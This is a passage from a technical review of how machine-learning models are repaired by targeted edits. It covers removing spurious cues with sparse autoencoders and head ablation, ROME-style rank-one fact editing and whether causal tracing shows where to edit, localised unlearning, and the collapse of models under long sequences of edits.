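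| Train on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

With retraining, SHIFT came within three points of a classifier trained on balanced data without using labelled examples of male nurses or female professors, an advantage over last-layer retraining, which needs them. SHIFT also beat ablating the neurons and features that most affected gender predictions, even though Marks and colleagues used the balanced data to choose those.

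Marks and colleagues did not compare SHIFT with ablating 55 random features from the circuit, so it is unclear how much their judgement helped beyond the effect of removing most of the circuit. They also did not test the simplest correction, deleting first names and words such as "he" and "her" from the biographies. *Bias in Bios* (2019), which introduced the data, reports doing this and then examining other words that still served as proxies for gender. Deleting words might therefore remove less of the cue than SHIFT, but it requires no autoencoder.

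### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

Later work has reproduced the result on biographies. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports that SHIFT also reduced dependence on gender with differently trained autoencoders, and that using neurons instead again worked less well. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) uses a sparse linear classifier to find the circuit, and the method's worst-group accuracy matched or exceeded that of the best method not trained on balanced data.

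The test has also become part of SAEBench, a standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders. *AdaptiveK* (2025) gives the score as

score = (A_abl − A_base)/(A_oracle − A_base)

where the three terms are the accuracies after ablation, before ablation and for an ideal classifier. If training on balanced data counts as the ideal, SHIFT's accuracy on profession scores (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86. *Aligned Training* (2026) interprets a high score as a sign that the autoencoder has put the cue into features of its own. But the benchmark picks the features with a classifier that predicts gender, so it tests whether the cue is separable and not whether a person would recognise it.

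The same approach has worked less well on images. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) selected features that were more active when the cue was present and set them to zero, one layer at a time. They applied the same rule to ordinary neurons as a baseline. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent for the best layer.

| Task | Unchanged | Neurons ablated | Features ablated | Features ablated, other groups may lose up to 4% |
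|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 22.43 | 22.43 | 24.61 | 36.6 |
| CelebA: sex, where blond hair misleads | 77.78 | 78.89 | 81.11 | 86.67 |

Features worked better than neurons, but on Waterbirds the repaired model was still wrong on most images in the group where it did worst. Joseph and colleagues suggest that a diffuse cue such as a background mixes with other information in later layers. They had more success with typographic attacks, in which a word written on an object misleads CLIP. Accuracy on three test sets rose from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell by 0.7 percentage points. A defence that adds one learned token to the caption did about as well, with 73%, 66% and 83% on the three sets.

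Sparse autoencoders at first looked promising for spotting spurious correlations, but in a broader critique, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) achieved similar results with simple methods that don't use them. This weakens the case for training an autoencoder, which takes a lot of compute, when a simple classifier on the activations can reveal the same cue. It does not overturn the biography result, because spotting a cue is only part of SHIFT.

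### Rewriting one layer

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, changed weights permanently. They wanted a network trained on ImageNet to recognise vehicles on snowy roads. Their edit makes one layer treat snow as if it were road, so the missing value is already in the network:

1. Take a photograph of a police van on a road and paste snow texture over the road.
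2. Record the layer's input at the snowy spots and its output at the same spots in the original photograph.
3. Change the layer's weights so that the snowy input produces the original output.

The change has the form

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹d)ᵀ

Here d is the main direction of the snowy inputs, C describes how the layer's inputs usually vary, and Λ is a column of numbers found by training. This is a rank-one edit, which researchers also use to change facts in language models. In a linear layer, the edit changes the output for any input k by Λ multiplied by dᵀC⁻¹k, so the side effect on other inputs is proportional to their rescaled overlap with the snow direction, much as in the frost example.

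After this single artificial example, the network made fewer errors on real photographs of several kinds of vehicle in snow. Fine-tuning on the same example did not help. Among 246 ImageNet test images that contain snow, accuracy fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, or three images. In a second test, the researchers edited a version of CLIP to treat the written word "iPod" as blank space, which corrected every error the word had caused. Fine-tuning several layers also corrected many of these errors, but it harmed the model in other ways, such as lowering its accuracy on real iPods.

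Santurkar and colleagues then built a large set of artificial tests, such as cars with wooden wheels. They edited the network with examples from one class and tested it on others. Editing with three examples often reduced errors in the other classes by more than 20 percentage points, whereas fine-tuning usually caused more errors than it corrected.

The edit needed very little data, but choosing which layer to edit needed more. Santurkar and colleagues chose the layer by testing candidates on validation images, which included the classes they wanted the edit to reach. They also found that matching the layer's outputs over the whole image worked better than matching them only where the concept appeared. The results are strong evidence that a small weight change can carry over to new classes, but weaker evidence that precise localisation is necessary.

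### What edits do to other images

An edit can pass a test on ordinary images and still make a network more fragile. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Edit at your own risk*, using the vehicles on snow and 136 artificial editing tasks, such as mountains in autumn colours. They measured accuracy on corrupted images, such as blurred or noisy ones, for both the network's original task and the edited concept.

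Every editing method Brown and colleagues tried lowered accuracy on corrupted images for the original task. The edited concepts were also harder to recognise under corruption. At every strength of corruption, rewriting harmed the original task less than training all the weights of one layer towards the same target. Among the three methods they could rank consistently on the edited concept, rewriting lost the least accuracy and fine-tuning from the chosen layer to the output lost the most. A simpler low-rank edit, which leaves out the adjustment for common inputs, was less robust to corruption than rewriting on the edited concept.

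Brown and colleagues also tried going only part of the way from the old weights W to the new weights W′:

W_α = (1 − α)W + αW′

With α = 0 the network is unchanged, and with α = 1 the edit applies in full. Intermediate values usually gave a better balance of old and new accuracy than a linear trade-off would, even when only one layer had changed. Experiments on CLIP compared this one-layer version with interpolating all the weights, using two digit-recognition tasks and one distance-estimation task. Interpolating all the weights gave the better balance on both digit tasks, but changing a single late layer could do better on distance estimation. The one-layer version also kept more accuracy on corrupted images, paintings and drawings for some layers, and less for others. In most cases, accuracy on these images still fell as α rose, so interpolation limits the loss of accuracy but does not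 prevent it.

The study has two technical flaws. Some editing examples came from the same images that the researchers later corrupted for testing, though these were on average only 0.2% of the test images. This overlap would tend to raise the edited networks' accuracy, so it does not explain why their accuracy fell. The researchers' version of rewriting also centred the layer's inputs, unlike the original method, so the ranking of methods is less certain than the overall decline.

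### Recognising and separating the cue

SHIFT and the original head ablation both depend on a person recognising the cue, and people can misjudge what a component does. In *FIND* (2020), crowdworkers looked at word clouds for 30 features of a text classifier and said which class each one suggested. The researchers disabled a feature if the majority's answer did not match how the classifier used it. This reduced gender bias on biographies but increased it on two sets of abusive comments, where many features responded to phrases that were both abusive and gender-related. Disabling 18 of the 30 features instead of 12 reduced the bias on almost every measure.

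Group labels can replace this judgement, as in Locate-Then-Correct, but someone must then know the cue well enough to label it. Yeo and colleagues needed labels for only about 20% of their validation images. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) mentions a method by Kuhn and colleagues that detects and suppresses misleading cues in transformers without group labels.

Even a widely recognised cue may share components with useful information. Some features in *FIND* responded to phrases such as "she supervises nursing students", which contain both a gender and an occupation. *GKnow* (2026) examines the neurons that language models use for gender, in which stereotypes and facts are entangled. Ablating these neurons made pronouns less likely, as intended, but also made unrelated words such as verbs more likely. Ablating only the neurons tied to stereotypes had too little effect to change the models' final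 predictions.

Sparse autoencoders do not always solve this problem. According to *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), an autoencoder that uses the wrong number of features at a time can learn incorrect ones, and simple correlations between the true features are enough to cause this. A spurious correlation is one such correlation if it also appears in the autoencoder's training data. Redundancy among attention heads is another obstacle. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reports that researchers can remove 70–90% of heads without catastrophic failure, so other heads may still supply a cue after an engineer ablates the obvious ones.

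On Waterbirds, Yeo and colleagues found that some of CLIP's heads seemed to link the background to the type of bird, while others carried the background itself. CLIP could name the background much better after they ablated the linking heads than after they ablated the background heads. Editing only the linking heads could therefore break the misleading link while keeping information that another task might need. For gender and occupation, however, the same heads performed both functions.

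How much of the cue is removed also matters. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) describes a permanent edit that weakens a cue by an adjustable amount. On MetaShift, the best setting brought worst-group accuracy to within 0.1 points of average accuracy. Weakening the cue further lowered worst-group accuracy because a different group, whose predictions still relied on the cue, became the worst.

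## Fact-editing experiments: whether locating a fact shows where to edit

An engineer can remove a misleading cue by setting its contribution to zero or to an average, but an outdated fact needs a specific replacement. When a country elects a new prime minister, people still ask "Who is the prime minister?", but the right answer changes. A changed fact is therefore a very small concept shift that affects only the few questions that depend on it. It already meets two of the five conditions, because little has changed and the engineer knows the new value. This makes facts a good test of whether the place where a network stores information is also the best place to change it.

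### Causal tracing

The standard method for locating a fact in a language model comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They describe a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as the Space Needle, its location and Seattle. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching with three kinds of run:

1. Clean run: give the model the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" and store its activations for every token at every layer.
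2. Corrupted run: add random noise to the numbers that represent the words "Space Needle". The model can no longer tell what the subject is, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. Restored run: keep the noise, but put back one stored activation, for one token at one layer. Let the model finish and record how much of the lost probability returns.

Researchers repeat the third run for each token and layer. The tracing effect of an activation is the probability of the right answer in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run.

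Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation, at the last token of the subject in layer 15, brought back 8.7 points. At that token, the feed-forward blocks had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They hypothesized that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject, and that attention in later layers copies this information to the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer.

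### Rewriting one fact

To test whether these feed-forward blocks store facts, Meng and colleagues built an editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which treats the second weight matrix W of a feed-forward block as a memory. The matrix receives a key k, the activations that identify a subject, and returns a value Wk, which carries information about that subject. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

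1. Find the key k\* by averaging the block's inner activations at the last token of "Space Needle" over several short texts that end with the name.
2. Find a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" when the block outputs it. A penalty discourages values that change how the model completes "Space Needle is a".
3. Change the weights so that the key returns the new value:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

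C describes the keys that the block usually receives, estimated from Wikipedia text. Multiplying W′ by k\* cancels the denominator and leaves exactly v\*. The formula has the same form as the edit that made an image classifier treat snow as road, and its side effects depend on overlap in the same way. Suppose the rescaled overlap between k\* and the key for another Seattle landmark is a tenth of the rescaled overlap between k\* and itself. The block's output for that landmark then shifts by a tenth of the change made for the Space Needle.

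Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a data set of deliberately false statements. The model prefers the true answer before the edit, so prior knowledge of the new answer can't explain a successful edit. The table gives results for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, each made separately. Each figure is the percentage of prompts where the model gave the desired answer a higher probability than the other one.

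| Method | New answer, original prompt | New answer, reworded prompt | Old answer kept for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning one layer, with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |

ROME was the only method whose edits both carried over to new wordings and left similar subjects mostly unchanged. When Meng and colleagues tried it at different layers and tokens, it worked best at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where tracing had also found its strongest early effects. They concluded that facts are stored in the middle feed-forward blocks and that tracing had identified the right place to edit.

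The same group later used this reasoning to design MEMIT, which spreads the change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once. Making many edits can damage a model, but that is a separate problem from choosing the right layer.

### Testing the match fact by fact

The 2022 conclusion came from comparing averages, and tracing effects and editing success can both peak in the middle layers on average even if tracing an individual fact doesn't show where to edit it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether it does, using GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and 652 facts that the model could already complete correctly. ROME and MEMIT usually edit GPT-J within layers 4 to 9, but tracing placed many of the facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If tracing shows where to edit, edits to layer 17 should work better on facts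 traced to that layer than on facts traced elsewhere.

Hase and colleagues edited each fact at nine different layers and measured success with a rewrite score:

rewrite score = (new probability − old probability) / (1 − old probability)

The score is the rise in the probability of the answer that the edit is meant to insert, divided by the largest rise possible. If an edit raises that probability from 0.02 to 0.90, the score is 0.88/0.98, or about 0.90. The paper compared this score with the share of the lost probability that tracing recovered at the same layer. Tracing restored the feed-forward outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time.

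At layer 6, ROME's default, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also used regression to predict the rewrite score. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

Tracing may have had little variance to explain because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Much of the variance probably came from failures at that layer. But tracing also added little for outcomes with more room to vary. For success on reworded prompts, the layer explained only 27.9% of the variance, and tracing added just 2.4 percentage points.

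### Other kinds of edit

Inserting a false answer might be the wrong test, because it does not require removing the old fact from wherever it is stored. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other editing problems, each closer in some way to causal tracing. They used four methods, which were ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning one layer and fine-tuning five layers, with a limit on how far each weight could move. The examples in the table use the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". The third column gives the range over the four methods, and the last gives the largest gain for any of them.

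| Editing problem | Aim | Variance explained by layer alone | Most that tracing added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | Answer "Sweden" | 67.7–94.7% | 0.2 points |
| Tracing Reversal | Give the answer the model gives when noise hides the subject | 6.7–75.1% | 1.5 points |
| Fact Erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 64.3–92.5% | 0.3 points |
| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 38.3–90.5% | 1.1 points |
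| Fact Forcing | Answer "Spain" even when noise hides the subject | 34.5–69.7% | 3.2 points |

Fact Forcing was the one weak success. It uses the same noisy input as causal tracing and also aims to restore the right answer. Tracing added 2.7 points for fine-tuning one layer and 3.2 for fine-tuning five, but less than one point for ROME and MEMIT. Hase and colleagues say Fact Forcing has little practical significance, and even here an engineer would do better to ignore the tracing results and always edit an early-to-middle layer.

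The finding held when Hase and colleagues repeated the main analysis with GPT-2 XL, a second data set and a locating method that sets activations to zero. They also examined 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, where the location should have mattered most. Tracing still added at most 3.2 points. The experiments covered only short English prompts and two fairly small models, so the finding may not apply to other kinds of knowledge.

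### Why the two can come apart

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, so a fact can build up over many layers. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what earlier or later layers contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Similarly, in the image classifiers that Lee and colleagues damaged with noise, retraining one block could compensate for a fault in another.

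Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle feed-forward blocks could hold any fact equally well. If so, we shouldn't expect tracing a fact to identify the best layer for editing it. But this explanation is incomplete. Meng and colleagues cite evidence that reordering a transformer's layers has little effect, while Hase and colleagues cite evidence that it can do great damage. If later layers depend on receiving the right information from earlier ones, it is surprising that an edit works almost anywhere.

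Another possibility is that the tracing results are correct but a poor guide to editing. Tracing identifies which activations carry the fact when the model runs, but changing the weights there may not be the best way to alter the answer.

Hase and colleagues still see some value in tracing. It pointed to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better than at other tokens, and the average tracing results led to a layer that works well. This supports using interpretability to choose a general region of a network, but not to choose a different layer for each fact. An engineer can choose the layer by trying several and measuring the results.

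### Targeting the place where a fact is looked up

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that the problem lies in the kind of localisation. Methods such as causal tracing identify components that affect the final answer. Some of these may only put a fact into the right form of words, and editing them can leave the fact itself in place. Guo and colleagues instead looked for the layers that retrieve the fact.

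One of their data sets covered 1,567 athletes who play baseball, basketball or football. They trained simple classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer. The layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose fastest presumably look up the sport. For facts that do not fall into a few categories, they traced which feed-forward blocks supplied information to the components that produce the answer. They then fine-tuned only the lookup layers on the new answers, with penalties for forgetting other facts or general language.

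The tests used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The selections based on lookup, on causal tracing and on chance all had the same number of trainable parameters, and a further baseline trained the whole model. Guo and colleagues compared the edits in three ways:

- They asked for the new fact in a multiple-choice question, though training had used only sentence completion. When they edited individual athletes, the lookup edits gave the new answer more often than any other method, by over 40%.
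- They retrained the edited model on half of the original facts and checked whether the other half came back. After edits located by causal tracing, up to 63% of the old accuracy returned, compared with about 20% after lookup edits.
- They read the sport from the model's activations again. After the other edits, the early layers still represented the old sport, almost perfectly in the case of causal tracing. After lookup edits, the new sport appeared earlier and more consistently.

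The advantage was smaller when they reassigned every player of one sport to golf, where most methods did about equally well. For the more varied facts, lookup edits did better on multiple-choice and reworded questions, but retraining did not bring back the old answers after any method, so the retraining test could not distinguish the methods.

These results are consistent with those of Hase and colleagues. Guo and colleagues also found that causal tracing often did no better than updating the entire model. They chose one set of layers for all the athletes rather than a separate layer for each, and the advantage of editing those layers appeared mainly in tests that went beyond the trained prompt. Their work suggests that a prompt-level measure such as the rewrite score can miss a benefit of choosing the right components. Finding those components also required manual analysis of each data set.

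### Questions that need more than one fact

A new fact should also change the answers to questions that depend on it. After an edit to the name of the prime minister, a model may still give the old prime minister's party when someone asks which party the prime minister leads. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, locate a circuit for each such chain of facts and train only the weight matrices in it. Their method, MCircKE, works as follows:

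1. Write a question that needs several facts, such as the name of the head of state of the country of which Fernando Santos is a citizen. Write a matching question about someone from another country.
2. Score every connection in the model by how much the difference between the two questions changes the answer through it. The method estimates this from gradients at five points between the two inputs.
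3. Keep the few thousand connections with the largest scores.
4. Add LoRA matrices to the modules in this circuit and train them on the single changed fact.

The table shows the percentage of questions the edited models answered correctly. CaKE is an earlier method that fine-tunes on extra examples of reasoning with the new fact.

| Method | GPT-2 Large, several steps | GPT-2 Large, one step | GPT-J, several steps | GPT-J, one step |
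|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 15.0 | 53.0 | 23.2 | 52.5 |
| LoRA on the full model | 24.1 | 48.9 | 9.8 | 47.6 |
| CaKE | 35.0 | 71.7 | 56.3 | 85.3 |
| MCircKE | 50.4 | 64.9 | 59.3 | 85.2 |

The gain over CaKE was 15 points on the smaller model but only 3 on the larger one. Zhao and colleagues also compared training the circuit with training other parts of GPT-2 Large, or all of it, on 1,000 cases. Accuracy on multi-step questions was 67.7% for the circuit, 39.3% for the whole model, 26.0% for all the feed-forward blocks and 15.1% for a random set of connections the same size as the circuit.

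This is some of the best evidence that a located circuit can help, but it has limits. The search for the circuit starts from a multi-step question, whereas ROME is given only the changed fact. The random control had as many connections as the circuit, but may have involved a different number of weight matrices. Zhao and colleagues also tested only one edit at a time. They found that circuits for different facts overlapped far more than random sets do, so editing one shared circuit might give much of the benefit without a new search for every edit.

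*Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) repaired a different failure, in which the model knows two facts but does not combine them. When asked for the nationality of the creator of C. Auguste Dupin, a fictional French detective, a model answered "France", although the creator was Edgar Allan Poe, an American. To find the fault, Li and colleagues ran the model on questions like this and on simpler ones that name the intermediate answer, here Poe. They then copied the output of one module at a time from the simpler run into the harder one. In LLaMA-2-7B, attention in layers 18 and 19 had the largest effect.

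The paper's method, CREME, applies ROME's formula to the output matrix of that attention module. It takes the key from the harder question and the value from the simpler one, so the engineer does not have to supply the correct answer. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model gave the correct answer a higher probability than its original wrong answer.

| Model | Edited question, before → after | Reworded question, before → after |
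|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 59.5 → 87.5 | 35.7 → 52.9 |
| OpenAlpaca-3B | 58.0 → 95.3 | 42.7 → 70.5 |

One edit also made correct answers more likely on other questions about the same intermediate fact, such as where Dupin's creator died. This comes closer to restoring accuracy than inserting a false fact does, because the model was wrong before the edit. The best layers to edit matched the ones Li and colleagues had located, but this was a match between averages, like the one from 2022. A fact-by-fact test like that of Hase and colleagues could show whether the match holds for individual questions.

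### Tests with a known location

A failed edit can mean that location does not matter or that the locating method chose the wrong place. Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024), in *Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing*, found that the place holding a fact can be harder to edit. They divided GPT-2's parameters into a half that best reproduced its behaviour on a task and the remaining half. The remaining half learned new facts, such as "A British Shorthair is a kind of dog", more easily. Two random halves showed no such difference. But Ge and colleagues switched off one half while editing the other, so the half that held the old answer may have had more to unlearn.

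Other researchers have removed the uncertainty about location by putting the knowledge in a chosen place first. Most of this work concerns unlearning, which removes knowledge without replacing it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, first tested three existing locating methods on facts about fictitious authors. In two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, training a random 10% of the feed-forward value vectors gave a better balance of forgetting and retention than training the 10% that any of the methods selected. (A value vector is one row of a feed-forward block's second weight matrix.)

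In their main experiment, they taught the models the facts by training only a random 10% of the value vectors. They then tried to remove the facts by training either the same vectors or a different random 10%. The choice made no significant difference across four unlearning methods and both models. For one method on the 8-billion-parameter model, the score for the balance between forgetting and retention was 0.619 with the original vectors and 0.625 with different ones. The different vectors were even about as good as the original ones at reproducing the layer outputs of a model that had never learned the facts.

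In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, confining each group's details to 5% of the eligible weights. They then scored each unlearning method on how well its changes picked out the weights that held the details, with 0.5 meaning chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, scored only 0.515, yet it removed the addresses almost as well as a simple method that was given the true location and scored 0.915.

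The difference appeared after further training on other people's details, when the model that had unlearned at the true location revealed the fewest of the supposedly forgotten email addresses. But SimNPO was just as resistant to revealing phone numbers and driver's licences. The two methods also had different training objectives, so location may not explain the whole difference.

Together with the sports experiments, this suggests that the right location matters more for removing knowledge thoroughly than for changing an answer. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu et al., 2025) supports a similar conclusion. Existing unlearning methods barely changed the parameter vectors that encode a concept and mostly suppressed their use, while deleting those vectors removed the knowledge and made it harder to recover with adversarial prompts. *Improved Localized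 Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization* (Torkzadehmahani et al., 2025) also found that fine-tuning only the parameters judged critical gave a better balance between unlearning and accuracy than earlier methods.

How much a fact shares its parameters with other knowledge may matter as much as where it is located. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six small language models on Wikipedia, using a form of gradient routing to separate biology from other subjects to different degrees. They then removed the biology with three standard methods that used no information about how the models had been trained. For the same amount of forgetting, the ordinary model lost about four times as much other knowledge as the best-separated models with two of the methods, and 1.3 times as much with the third.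 Separation therefore reduced the damage even though the methods did not use the location of the biology parameters.

Localisation need not take long. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) describes an unlearning method that uses activation patching, and reports that locating the components of an 8-billion-parameter model took about 14 minutes. Retraining all the parameters took 18.5 hours, and the whole unlearning procedure was about 34 times faster, which implies that it took about 33 minutes. Localisation therefore took over 40% of the procedure's time, which a method that trains random parameters would save.

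### From a fact to a statistical pattern

An engineer who replaces one fact knows exactly what the new answer should be. ROME can turn "Paris" into a target value and write it into the weights in one step. After people start getting up later, however, the new electricity demand at seven in the morning can only be estimated. If demand at that hour varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 1 gigawatt, the average of five independent mornings has a standard error of 1/√5, or about 0.45 gigawatts. An edit that matches this average exactly also writes its sampling error into the forecaster.

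The key is also harder to choose, because seven o'clock comes every day, whereas few prompts contain "Space Needle". If demand at seven should fall by 3 gigawatts on weekdays and stay the same on Sundays, an edit to a key that represents only the hour will make the forecast wrong on either weekdays or Sundays. The engineer needs a key for weekday mornings alone, or several edits. Meng and colleagues note that they did not investigate numerical knowledge, so it is uncertain whether a forecaster's daily pattern has keys and values of this kind.

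Success is also measured differently, since most of these experiments test whether a model gives an answer the researchers chose, often a false one, rather than whether it regains accuracy on new data. Testing whether an edit carries over to other wordings is still useful, because a corrected morning pattern in a forecasting model should similarly work in all kinds of weather. Resistance to relearning is less useful in forecasting, because the old pattern may return when a lockdown ends and the model would then need to relearn it.

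## Long sequences of changes: edits compared with other ways of updating

Data that change once usually change again. A forecasting model edited for a lockdown needs another edit when offices reopen, and a language model may need thousands of corrections a year to stay current with the news. In most fact-editing experiments, researchers apply each edit to a fresh copy of the original model. When they add each edit on top of the earlier ones, the model eventually stops working.

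### How edits accumulate

In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B with MEMIT, the method that spreads each change over several layers. Afterwards, the model rated the new answer more likely than the old one in only 65.7% of cases, and it still rated the old answer more likely for similar subjects in 51.6%. The test compares only two answers, so a model that has lost all its knowledge still scores about 50%.

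The damage can start much earlier, within 100 edits. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used MEMIT to make five batches of 20 edits to the same model. The first batch worked well at first, but its success rate fell sharply as they added the others, and the later batches were less successful when they were made.

One cause is that the edited weights grow. In GPT-2 XL, the norm (overall size) of the edited matrices rose with all four types of editing method tested in *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025). Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) explain in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* that this does harm because a layer with inflated weights contributes too much to the model's output and outweighs the other layers. They also found that the methods overfit, making the model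 more confident in each new answer than necessary.

The other cause is interference between updates, which also speeds up the growth. Suppose each of 2,000 updates has a norm of 1. If they are all at right angles to one another, their sum has a norm of √2000, or about 45. If every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.1, the norm is √(2000 + 0.1 × 2000 × 1999), or about 634. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) prove in *BetaEdit* that penalising each update for disturbing earlier edits keeps the total change smaller. This helps explain why the penalty protects general abilities as well as the earlier edits. The proof assumes that no two updates point in opposing directions, which would not hold for a forecasting model that has to learn a lockdown pattern and later unlearn it.

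### AlphaEdit and its limits

AlphaEdit is meant to prevent the damage by restricting where an update can act. As in ROME, an edit changes a matrix W that turns keys into values.

1. Collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a table K₀.
2. Find the directions that these keys hardly use. These are the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ whose eigenvalues are below 0.01.
3. Build a matrix P that keeps only those directions, and apply the update as ΔP instead of Δ.

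If the keys had no component in those directions, ΔPK₀ would be zero, so (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ and the old facts would keep their exact values. Directions with this property form the null space of K₀. In the earlier forecasting example, this projection gives the edit that corrected early mornings without affecting frost, but the null space contained no edit once Sundays also had to be protected.

Real layers have the same problem. Liu and colleagues point out that K₀K₀ᵀ usually has no eigenvalues that are exactly zero, so AlphaEdit has to treat small ones as zero. Each edit then disturbs the old facts slightly, and the disturbances add up. Over 2,000 edits to Llama 3, AlphaEdit's disturbances were often larger than those from MEMIT, which has no projection.

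AlphaEdit nevertheless did much better than MEMIT in Fang and colleagues' test. After 2,000 AlphaEdit edits, Llama 3 gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 98.9% of cases, but its score for similar subjects fell from 89.5% to 67.9%.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reproduced these scores and then kept editing. At 5,000 edits, all four models they tested scored 48–49% on the new answers, no better than chance. But at 10,000 edits, GPT-J was back at 97.8%. More edits should not repair a broken model, and Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real. The decline in Llama 3 8B is easier to believe, because its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits. On two models with different designs, Phi-3 and Gemma 2, AlphaEdit had already failed at 2,000 edits.

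Liu and colleagues used a stricter measure, counting an edit as successful only if the new answer was the most probable of all possible answers. A broken model scores zero on this test. They made one edit at a time and added the penalty for disturbing earlier edits to every method in the table. The figures are the percentages of edits that succeeded on CounterFact, the set of false statements used to test ROME.

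| Model and method | 300 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | 99.3 | 87.1 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit | 97.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B, BetaEdit | 96.8 | 89.0 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3 4B, MEMIT | 97.0 | 85.3 | 0 |
| Qwen3 4B, AlphaEdit | 98.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 4B, BetaEdit | 98.0 | 90.3 | 78.5 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 97.8 | 74.5 | 27.2 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 95.9 | 82.6 |
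| GPT-J, BetaEdit | 98.8 | 96.6 | 86.0 |

MEMIT kept working through more edits than AlphaEdit on two of the three models. MEMIT keeps a penalty for changing old facts, which AlphaEdit drops because its projection is supposed to make the penalty unnecessary. BetaEdit restores the penalty and recalculates the projection every 1,000 edits so that it also protects earlier edits. Even so, after 10,000 edits with BetaEdit, Llama 3 got only 10.2% of unrelated facts right, down from 21.8% before editing.

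### Longer sequences

Other methods address weight growth more directly. ENCORE, from Gupta and colleagues, stops optimising each edit early and limits the norm, which allowed 10,000 edits without loss of performance on other tasks. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) describes REVIVE, which protects the directions in which a weight matrix acts most strongly, and tests it over 20,000 edits. *MEMOIR* (2025) reports 87% success on the edited questions after 15,000 edits to Llama 3, compared with 2% for AlphaEdit.

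The longest sequence of edits is in *UltraEdit* (2025), which reports high accuracy after as many as 2 million edits. Its method computes each change in one step and rescales it using running statistics from all the edits so far. *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods of this kind collapse immediately without the rescaling. The paper also proves that the rescaling, combined with a penalty on large changes, makes successive updates nearly orthogonal and keeps their norms bounded, which addresses both causes of collapse.

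Those sequences mostly consist of edits to different subjects. A forecaster would not have that advantage, because correcting the demand forecast for seven in the morning would use similar keys every day. Liu and colleagues show the effect of similar keys by attaching each edit to the last word of the prompt instead of to the subject. That word is often a common one, such as "is", so many edits share almost the same key. Success on Llama 3 fell to 54.7% after 300 edits and to zero by 2,000, even with the penalty that protects earlier edits. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026), which studies repeated edits to the same subject, reports a decline on Llama 3.1 8B between 20 and 40 consecutive edits.

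### When the model has to answer unaided

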